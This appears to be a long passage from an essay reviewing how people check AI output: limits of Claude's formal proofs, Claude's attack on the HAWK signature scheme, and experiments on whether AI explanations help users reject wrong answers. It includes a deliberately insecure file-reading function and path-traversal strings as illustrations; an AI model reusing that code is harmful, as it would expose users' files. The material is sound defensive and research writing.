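A checked proof establishes that a program, as described, meets its specification, but the user still has to know what the specification covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the main result. The proofs apply to 239 test programs and show that these exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume simplified descriptions of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. Someone who calls a library in a way that the tests don't, or compiles it for another type of processor, can't assume that the guarantee still holds.

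A program can also be insecure without crashing. The unprotected database query runs normally when an attacker uses it, so a valid proof that it never crashes would leave the vulnerability in place. A better specification would require that no text from a visitor becomes part of a command. If the specification covered only the customer's name, Claude could prove it and the checker would accept the proof, but the sort column would still be open to attack. The specification would then have the same omission that made the assistant's note misleading. A user who reads it has a better chance of noticing the gap, because the specification is far shorter than the proof and states exactly what it covers.

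Some specifications are easy to judge. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude's proof is 13 million lines of the proof language Lean, but the theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can confirm that this is the right statement, and that the few definitions it uses are right, without reading the proof. Published standards can serve a similar purpose for software, though most software has none. OpenNET reports that the project also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the standard for its data format.

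Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an added difficulty when the AI also writes the description of the code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a few short prompts to have a Claude model translate one of the company's software packages into Lean, and got 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't show the code is correct, because a proof about a translation applies to the real program only if the translation is accurate. The 123-library project largely avoided this problem by working from the compiled code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which has an interest in emphasising the work that still needs experts, but their logical point holds regardless.

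Models are also getting better at writing specifications. ScienceToStartup, a site that rates research for its commercial potential, summarises a 2026 paper in which Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of a set of benchmark problems. The benchmark's own scoring also accepted 81.3 percent. The gap suggests that it can be difficult to judge whether a specification is right, even for benchmark problems, which come with a clear description of what the program should do. The programmer with the database query, however, may never have written down that visitors must not see one another's orders.

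### Who checks when a model finds what experts missed

A working attack is simpler evidence than a proof because people can see whether it succeeds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Browsers use digital signatures to confirm that a website is genuine. The flaw was in the scheme's mathematics, not in anyone's code. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that years of expert review had missed it and that Claude Mythos Preview found it in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack halved HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers usually measure in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the bits reduces the work to its square root.

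Even if experts missed the flaw, others can check the model's finding, because checking an attack is much easier than discovering it. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack recovers a secret key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anyone with such a machine can create a new key, run the attack and compare the results without following Claude's reasoning or understanding the hidden symmetry that the attack exploits.

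This kind of check is not always possible. Attacking larger versions of HAWK takes far more computing, so people have to rely on a mathematical estimate of how much. Claude's other result, on the AES cipher, made an existing attack 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and still needs an impractical amount of data, so nobody can confirm the result by breaking a real message. Cryptographers have to read the argument instead, with the same risk as any other reader of believing a plausible mistake.

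It then matters who the readers are. Anthropic's researchers directed and verified the work, but the company benefits from impressive results. HAWK's designers had strong reason to look for a mistake in the attack, yet they withdrew the scheme from the competition to become a US standard, according to *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. Their withdrawal is therefore stronger evidence that the attack works than Anthropic's own verification.

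Confirming a flaw also doesn't establish how much it matters. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) covers a later case in which unreleased Claude models discovered a theoretical quantum attack on two encryption standards. The attack weakens the underlying mathematics only slightly, and reviewers said current data remains safe. That judgment depends on which systems are in use and what attackers can do, which people can't learn from the attack itself.

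Most vulnerabilities are much easier to demonstrate than a weakness in a cipher. If an AI system warns that the sort column is unprotected, the programmer can ask for an input that exploits the flaw and try that input on a test copy of the database.

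## Do explanations improve judgment or only raise acceptance?

If explanations only persuade, H and F should rise by similar amounts, because people accept more answers of both kinds. If explanations improve judgment, H should rise more than F, or F should fall. In most experiments H rises, but the change in F is less consistent and seems to depend partly on what other information people have for judging the answer.

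### Five kinds of support on hard science problems

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but had no other way to check the answer, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them problems from JEE-Bench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment.

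The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation or a two-sided explanation. For the post-hoc explanation, the researchers told DeepSeek V3 to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the two-sided explanation, they asked for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not.

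Their main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| What participants saw | H | F | H − F | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% | 60.4% |
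| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The paper also reports H under the name "recall", with values up to 1.4 points different, so small differences in the table mean little.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall while overreliance rises. With post-hoc explanations, people accepted more wrong answers than with the answer alone, but false trust was lower because they also accepted many more right ones. False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so comparing it across systems with different error rates would be misleading. If the AI were wrong 10 percent of the time and people's acceptance rates for right answers and for wrong answers did not change, false trust would be about 9 percent with the answer alone and 8 percent with post-hoc explanations.

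### Whether only two-sided explanations helped

In Palod and colleagues' study, H − F was 6.2 points with the answer alone and at least 15 with every kind of explanation, and the full reasoning trace did as well as the two-sided explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

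People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with the two-sided explanation, the trace summary or the full trace than with the answer alone, although the paper says only the two-sided explanation had this effect. The trace summary raised acceptance of right answers by 5.6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 3.2 points, while the full trace lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. Only the post-hoc explanation raised F. The paper also says that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

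The paper has stronger support for its claim that the full trace and the two-sided explanation work differently. They gave nearly the same d-prime (0.57 and 0.54, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone), but people who read the trace were also much more willing to accept answers. The criterion c, which is lower when people lean towards accepting, was −0.18 with the answer alone, −0.19 with the two-sided explanation and −0.39 with the trace. The trace therefore helped almost entirely by leading people to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected, while the two-sided explanation helped equally by leading them to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones.

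All these differences could be due to chance. The percentages imply 96 judgments of wrong answers in the answer-alone and two-sided groups and 100 in each of the others. People accepted 52 wrong answers with the answer alone and 45 with the two-sided explanation, which gives p of about .3 in a rough test that treats the judgments as independent. Even the increase in H − F from 6.2 to 21.0 points gives p of about .13. Half the judgments of wrong answers in every condition also concerned the same two problems, which everyone saw.

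Combining the four kinds of explanation gives a steadier estimate. H was 70.7 percent with an explanation and 60.4 percent without one, while F was 52.5 percent with an explanation and 54.2 percent without. The same rough test gives a p-value of about .06 for the difference in H. If anything, these results favour the view that explanations improve judgment, although people with explanations still accepted more than half the wrong answers.

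### Familiar problems and helpful explanations

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they immediately knew the answer had to give it first. The table shows the share of correct judgments, with false trust in brackets.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
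| Post-hoc explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Trace summary | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew the answer judged most accurately without an explanation, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. Everyone else did better with any kind of explanation than with none. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who aren't confident that they can solve a problem. But among people who said they couldn't solve it, those who saw the full trace had slightly higher accuracy and lower false trust than those who saw two-sided explanations. Each condition had only about 200 judgments across the three columns, so these comparisons are even less certain than the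 main ones.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The paper's percentages are detailed enough to calculate H and F separately for explanations they found helpful and those they didn't.

| Explanation | H, helpful | F, helpful | H, not helpful | F, not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Trace summary | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
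| Full trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
| Two-sided | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

When readers found a full trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, as the persuasion view predicts. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful, possibly because traces are harder to follow when the model has difficulty with a question, and readers took their confusion as a warning. Confusion would have been only a weak clue, since 56 percent of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. With two-sided explanations, by contrast, readers judged answers better when they found the explanation helpful.

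Readers sorted the explanations themselves, and some of the resulting groups are small, so the contrast may not be reliable. Palod and colleagues also warn against treating the higher accuracy with unhelpful traces as a sign of quality. If the contrast is real, rewriting traces to make them easier to follow could remove a useful warning.

### Arguments for both sides

One of the paper's examples suggests how a two-sided explanation could help. R1 had correctly solved a calculus problem. The case for its answer works through the solution, while the case against only lists possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one of the integrals. A reader who notices that the case against identifies no actual mistake has some reason to accept the answer. If R1 had made one, V3 might have pointed it out. But this works only if the model that writes the arguments can find the error.

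The fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* also tested two-sided text. Sixteen people read ChatGPT's verdict on each claim with an explanation, and another 16 read its arguments for and against the claim, without a verdict. People who read the one-sided explanation agreed with 87 percent of ChatGPT's right verdicts and 65 percent of its wrong ones. Those who read both sides reached the same conclusion as ChatGPT in 73 percent and 44 percent of these cases. The difference between the two rates, H − F, was 29 points with two-sided text and 22 with one-sided text. But ChatGPT was right on 78 percent of the claims, so the extra correct conclusions that people missed with two-sided text outnumbered the extra errors they avoided.

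Some readers had no way to choose between the two sides. For example, given the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT wrote a supporting argument that ranked him third and an opposing one that correctly ranked him fifth. In other cases ChatGPT failed to argue for its assigned side, so both texts reached the same conclusion. Readers mentioned such agreement in 27 percent of the reasons they gave for their decisions. A better model might argue both sides convincingly and remove this clue.

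Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that reading arguments for both answers mainly made people more reluctant to follow the AI. Their 192 participants answered two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could question a chatbot that they knew was usually right. Half first read AI-written arguments for both options. For this group, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the chatbot's answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with 5.0 for people who hadn't read the arguments. This difference did not depend detectably on whether the chatbot was right (p = .48).

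The planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments. Participants who had read both arguments were 73 percent accurate overall, compared with 69 percent without the arguments and 75 percent for the model alone. In an exploratory comparison, those who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, but anyone who follows a model less will catch more of its errors, even without better judgment.

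Longer debates have had better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after three rounds of discussion with either one AI adviser or two arguing opposite sides. All the advisers could cite sources. The single adviser argued for a randomly assigned position, which was wrong about half the time.

After discussion with a single adviser, agreement with the adviser's position rose from 62 to 84 percent in cases where it was right and from 39 to 63 percent in cases where it was wrong. These increases are almost equal, so the discussion persuaded people but barely helped them tell right positions from wrong ones. Final accuracy was 60.0 percent with one adviser and 70.1 percent with two (p < .01). The benefit of a second adviser was clear for people with mainstream views on COVID-19 but not statistically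 significant for sceptics.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = .028), while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started out worse than chance, which left more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, and with groups of that size, the difference between their final accuracies could easily be due to chance.

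Carro and colleagues describe the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed. Debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could use a text that the judge couldn't see. Without this advantage, debate did not consistently improve on having the judge answer directly. This suggests that a second side helps most when it can produce evidence the reader doesn't have.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that mentioned an alternative but gave only reasons why the AI's suggestion was better. People relied on wrong suggestions about as often as they did with ordinary one-sided explanations. When people decided first and then read why the AI's suggestion was better than their own choice, the explanation may even have cancelled the usual benefit of deciding first.

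### What else people have to judge by

The table compares one-sided explanations across several experiments. The trivia results come from Kim and colleagues, the used-car prices from Mishra and colleagues, and the fact-checking with two documents from *Show me the evidence*. The last row comes from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, in which the comparison group saw Wikipedia passages but no AI verdict.

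| Task and explanation | Other material | Change in H | Change in F | H − F without | H − F with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam problems, full trace | None | +14.6 | −0.2 | 6.2 | 21.0 |
| Exam problems, post-hoc | None | +13.6 | +3.8 | 6.2 | 16.0 |
| Trivia | None | +11.0 | +4.6 | −11.0 | −4.6 |
| Used-car prices | Details of the car | +4.7 | +2.3 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| Fact-checking | Two documents | +3.3 | +4.0 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
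| Trivia | Links to sources | +6.5 | +8.7 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Fact-checking | Ten passages | +8 | +11 | 33 | 30 |

H rose in every row. H − F rose by 6 to 15 points when people had only the question and the AI's answer, and fell by 1 to 3 points when they also had documents, passages or links. No single change in H − F is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the pattern makes sense, because an explanation gives some information to people who have no other evidence. When people already have evidence, the explanation may add little and draw their attention away from it.

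Kim and colleagues' values are negative because they chose trivia questions on which the wrong answer sounded more likely. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, a significant interaction (p < .001). On a question with two possible answers, this happens whenever people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, so it isn't evidence of worse judgment. They reported no significant interaction for agreement with the AI, which is the relevant test of discrimination.

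*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also compared explanations with evidence. Participants checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, with comparable quality. They also decided quickly with the explanations, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

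The exploratory sign of weaker discrimination in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues fits this pattern, since their participants had a table of facts with each prediction. The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues is an exception, because explanations improved both agreement with right answers and error recovery even though the questions contained everything people needed. Those explanations commented on all four options, so they were closer to two-sided text than to a defence of the AI's choice.

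The length of an explanation may matter too. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge a language model's answers to critical-thinking questions. The participants caught an estimated 54 percent of wrong answers with medium-length explanations, compared with 25 percent with short ones and 31 percent with long ones. They also accepted slightly more right answers with medium-length explanations. But only seven answers were wrong, two or three at each length, and those with medium-length explanations may have been easier to catch.

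### When better judgment still does harm

An explanation can improve discrimination and still leave the user worse off. This happens if F rises and accepting a wrong answer is costly enough. The average net effect of adding explanations, per AI answer, is

(1 − e) × change in H × B − e × change in F × C

Here e is the AI's actual error rate, B is the gain from accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and C is the loss from accepting a wrong one.

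In Kim and colleagues' results without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6, so people became better at telling them apart. Suppose the same changes occurred with an AI that was wrong 10 percent of the time. Among 1,000 answers, people would accept, on average, 99 more of the 900 right ones and 4.6 more of the 100 wrong ones. Explanations would do net harm if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 22 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. If accepting a sound database query saved a programmer half an hour, explanations would do net harm once accepting a flawed one wasted more than about 11 hours.

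This is only an illustration, because the AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment was wrong half the time, and people may respond differently to an AI that seldom errs. Even if they respond the same way, the threshold rises from 22 to about 240 when the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time. The 4.6-point rise in F is also uncertain, with a rough 95 percent interval from −2 to 11 points. If F rose by 11 points, the threshold would be only 9. If F didn't rise, explanations would do no net harm, however harmful an error was.

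The same formula can compare two kinds of explanation. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanation lowered H by 6.3 points and F by 11.1 relative to the post-hoc explanation. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the two-sided version is better once C is more than about 5 times B. Comparing the one-sided and two-sided explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* gives a threshold of about 6. Both estimates come from small samples, but they suggest that two-sided explanations are better when a missed error does several times as much harm as a needless rejection, even though they lead people to reject more right answers.

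## Does understanding an explanation protect the user?

If explanations mislead people who don't understand them, clearer writing or better-informed users might solve the problem. Whether this works depends on what counts as understanding. Researchers use the word for at least four things:

- following the words well enough to repeat what the explanation claims
- feeling that one understands
- knowing the subject well enough to notice a false or missing step
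- being able to do the task alone afterwards

A short piece of insecure code shows how these can come apart. A website lets visitors open files that other people have uploaded, and a coding assistant writes this function:

```
def read_upload(path):
    if path.startswith("/srv/uploads/"):
        return open(path).read()
```

The assistant explains that visitors can read only uploaded files, because the function refuses any path that doesn't begin with the name of the uploads folder. A reader who knows little about programming can follow this and feel sure that the code is safe. But in a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path `/srv/uploads/../passwords.txt` begins with the right name but leads to a file outside the uploads folder. Someone who doesn't know what the dots do can't discover this flaw from the explanation.

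A reader who spots the flaw may still be unable to repair it. If they make the function delete every `../` from the path, an attacker can write `....//`, which becomes `../` when the function deletes the `../` inside it. A better repair finds the file's actual location before checking the folder.

### The feeling of understanding

Explanations reliably make people feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of the factors behind an AI system's decisions, with and without a language model's written explanation of the chart. The written explanations raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and of trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

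A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the system more because they felt they understood it better. But the researchers didn't vary the feeling of understanding separately, so the two ratings may have risen together without one causing the other. They also measured only perceived understanding, so the higher ratings don't show that anyone read the charts more accurately.

People often overrate their understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday objects such as bicycles and zippers. Participants were confident until they had to explain in detail how the objects worked. Chromik and colleagues similarly found that users who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. A reader of the file function could test their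 own understanding by predicting what it does with a path that contains `..`.

### How sure the model is, and how sure readers are

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these are a rough guide to whether the answer it chooses is right. Users rarely see these probabilities and have to judge from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers, using experiments with 301 people. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

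In the first set of experiments, 122 participants each read 40 answers with ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Questions and model | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
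|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If confidence follows bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to a d-prime of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. The gap may be different in ordinary use, where models are right more often.

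In the second set, another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and expressed low, medium or high certainty. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident, but not better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and there was moderate evidence of no real difference between the two. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the expressed certainty regardless of how sure the model was.

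One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure, it gave this answer but added that the carts might be moving in different directions. A reader who pictures two carts stuck together can dismiss that doubt, but one who only recognises the technical vocabulary may take it seriously.

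Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the expressed certainty matched the model's confidence. With these responses, participants became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could sense that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

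People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers in it. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.60 for those who expected to get more than half of such questions right and 0.58 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a self-rating is also a feeling of understanding, so this result is weak evidence about people who really know the subject.

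### Doctors reading X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays, each with a finding suggested by an AI system, such as pneumonia, and said whether the finding was present. The suggestion was right 70 percent of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, the suggestion with a text explanation, the suggestion with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and the suggestion with both.

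Three expert radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, which is separate from whether the suggestion was right. For example, an explanation may correctly report cloudy areas at the base of both lungs but accompany a wrong suggestion, because these areas can be a sign of either pneumonia or a partly collapsed lung. The researchers called an explanation "insightful" if it was more accurate than most and came with a right suggestion, or less accurate than most and came with a wrong one.

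| Situation | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Text against heatmap | −6.2 points |
| Wrong suggestion | Text against both together | −7.3 points |
| Right suggestion, less accurate explanation | Text against heatmap | +6.6 points |
| Right suggestion, less accurate explanation | Text against both together | +5.7 points |
| Insightful explanation | Both together against suggestion alone | +6.3 points |
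| Insightful explanation | Both together against text | +7.1 points |

Text explanations mostly made participants more willing to agree with the AI's suggestion. This hurt them when the suggestion was wrong and helped them when a right suggestion came with a poor explanation. Across all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of support. The most harmful combination was a wrong suggestion with a relatively accurate explanation. Participants agreed with these suggestions 10.1 percentage points more often than when they saw no explanation. Checking each statement in such an explanation would not have revealed the error, because the mistake was in the conclusion.

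A heatmap that highlighted the wrong part of the lung seems to have warned participants that the suggestion might be wrong, but it also made them reject some correct suggestions. Participants liked heatmaps least and text most. They judged the system with heatmaps to be 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced the suggestions for both.

Several of these differences are uncertain, and some were no longer statistically significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The benefit of showing text and heatmap together remained significant when the explanation was insightful. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the participants' training protected them, but text explanations misled them even though they had a basic ability to read X-rays.

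### How much expertise helps

A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues gives a better estimate of how much experience helps. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
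|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy on mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be correct, but they were still wrong on more than half of those mammograms. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. The mammogram figures measure responses to suggestions, so they don't show whether experience protects people from persuasive explanations.

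Results with specialists were more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = .040).

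When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4 percent of cases with step-by-step explanations and 30.6 percent with the plain output, so it isn't clear that they used the steps to find errors. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote step by step (80 percent compared with 75 percent). An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step explanations (p = .016), but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases on which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats.

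A third group saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. These radiologists gave GPT-4's first choice in 80 percent of the cases where both that choice and its explanation were wrong. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so some mistakes may have been easier to accept than others. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that experts will catch an error just because the explanation mentions alternatives.

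Experts also catch large errors more easily than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29 percent of these errors when the rating was two points off, 41 percent when it was three points off and 55 percent when it was four. A small flaw in an otherwise sensible answer may therefore get past people who know the subject well.

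### Wrong reasons for right answers

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. Suppose the coding assistant repairs the file function properly, by working out the file's real location, but says the repair works by removing unusual characters from the path. A programmer who believes this may write a filter for unusual characters on the next project and leave the flaw in place.

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether wrong explanations affect people's later work. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, first with one of four kinds of support and then alone. Any AI classification that participants saw was correct. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the wrong ones pointed to features that didn't fit the building's style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language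 model scored the descriptions.

| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Classification only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Classification and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Classification and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The researchers call the harm from wrong explanations a "misinformation effect". People who had seen wrong explanations did worse when working alone than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .085 after correction). They did about as well as people who had seen only the classification, and better than people who had worked without AI. The experiment suggests that wrong explanations remove the benefit of correct ones, but gives little evidence that they leave people less able to do the task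 than no explanation would.

The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger for the written descriptions. People who had seen wrong explanations scored lower than those who had seen only classifications (p = .046), though not significantly lower than those who had seen correct explanations or had no AI. The group with correct explanations classified buildings best but didn't write the best descriptions, which suggests that doing a task and explaining why an answer is right are somewhat separate skills.

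Good explanations don't always teach people much, either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared explanations meant to teach people a strategy. A language model's explanations were rated highly by other language models, but people who read them learned no more than people who worked out the strategy themselves. Short explanations by human experts, focused on the main rule, helped learners who started out stronger. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that learners need some prior knowledge to benefit from an explanation.

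A wrong explanation can also lead people to reject a right answer immediately. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles, with answers from a simulated ChatGPT, to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence. Thirteen of the answers were right, and six of those came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the student had to find the odd word out. The AI correctly chose "flowers" but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

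In Cabitza and colleagues' experiment, when the AI's answer was right, students were less accurate if the explanation was misleading than if it was good (p < .001). Their confidence did not differ significantly (p = .086). Each puzzle came with only one kind of explanation, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may have been harder. The accuracy gap was larger for the weakest students than for the strongest, but both groups were chosen by their accuracy in the same experiment, which makes that comparison less reliable.

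They offer two accounts of the result that don't fit together well. In one, the bad explanation made students wary of the answer. In the other, students didn't notice that the explanation was bad and failed to check the answer. Students' confidence didn't change, which gives some support to the second account, but with only 22 students the evidence is weak. If the first account is right, spotting the false reason led students to make a mistake, so someone who finds a flaw in an explanation still has to check the answer.

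### Explanations that people find helpful

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared explanations produced by people with explanations produced by software. They gave 136 participants short passages, each with a question and an AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time. The explanations included highlighted words and written reasons, and participants believed that all of them came from the AI. Some participants saw no explanation.

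The passage contained everything participants needed. They accepted 515 of 544 right answers but also 261 of 544 wrong ones, which gives an H of 95 percent and an F of 48 percent. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", a phrase the passage connects with him, but the correct title was Khagan. Any fluent reader can follow that passage but has to compare it more closely with the question to see that the answer is wrong.

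The kind of explanation made no significant difference to performance. Participants who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 67.5 percent of answers correctly, compared with 76.7 percent for those who read explanations written by people and 72.5 percent for those who saw the same questions without explanations. With only 15 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

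People who rated the explanations as more helpful performed worse (r = −0.26), as did people who trusted the AI more (r = −0.38). This is partly due to the study's design. Nearly everyone accepted the AI's right answers, so performance depended mainly on how many wrong answers people rejected. People inclined to accept the AI's answers would score badly, and might also rate its explanations highly. The same people could have scored well with an AI that was usually right.

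The ratings were somewhat informative, since participants found explanations more helpful, on average, when the answer was right than when it was wrong. A feeling of understanding can also accompany good decisions, as in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where the explanations with the best ratings also led to the most accurate answers. But a designer who chose between explanations by ratings alone could not tell whether the best-rated ones also led to good decisions.

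### The knowledge that catches an error

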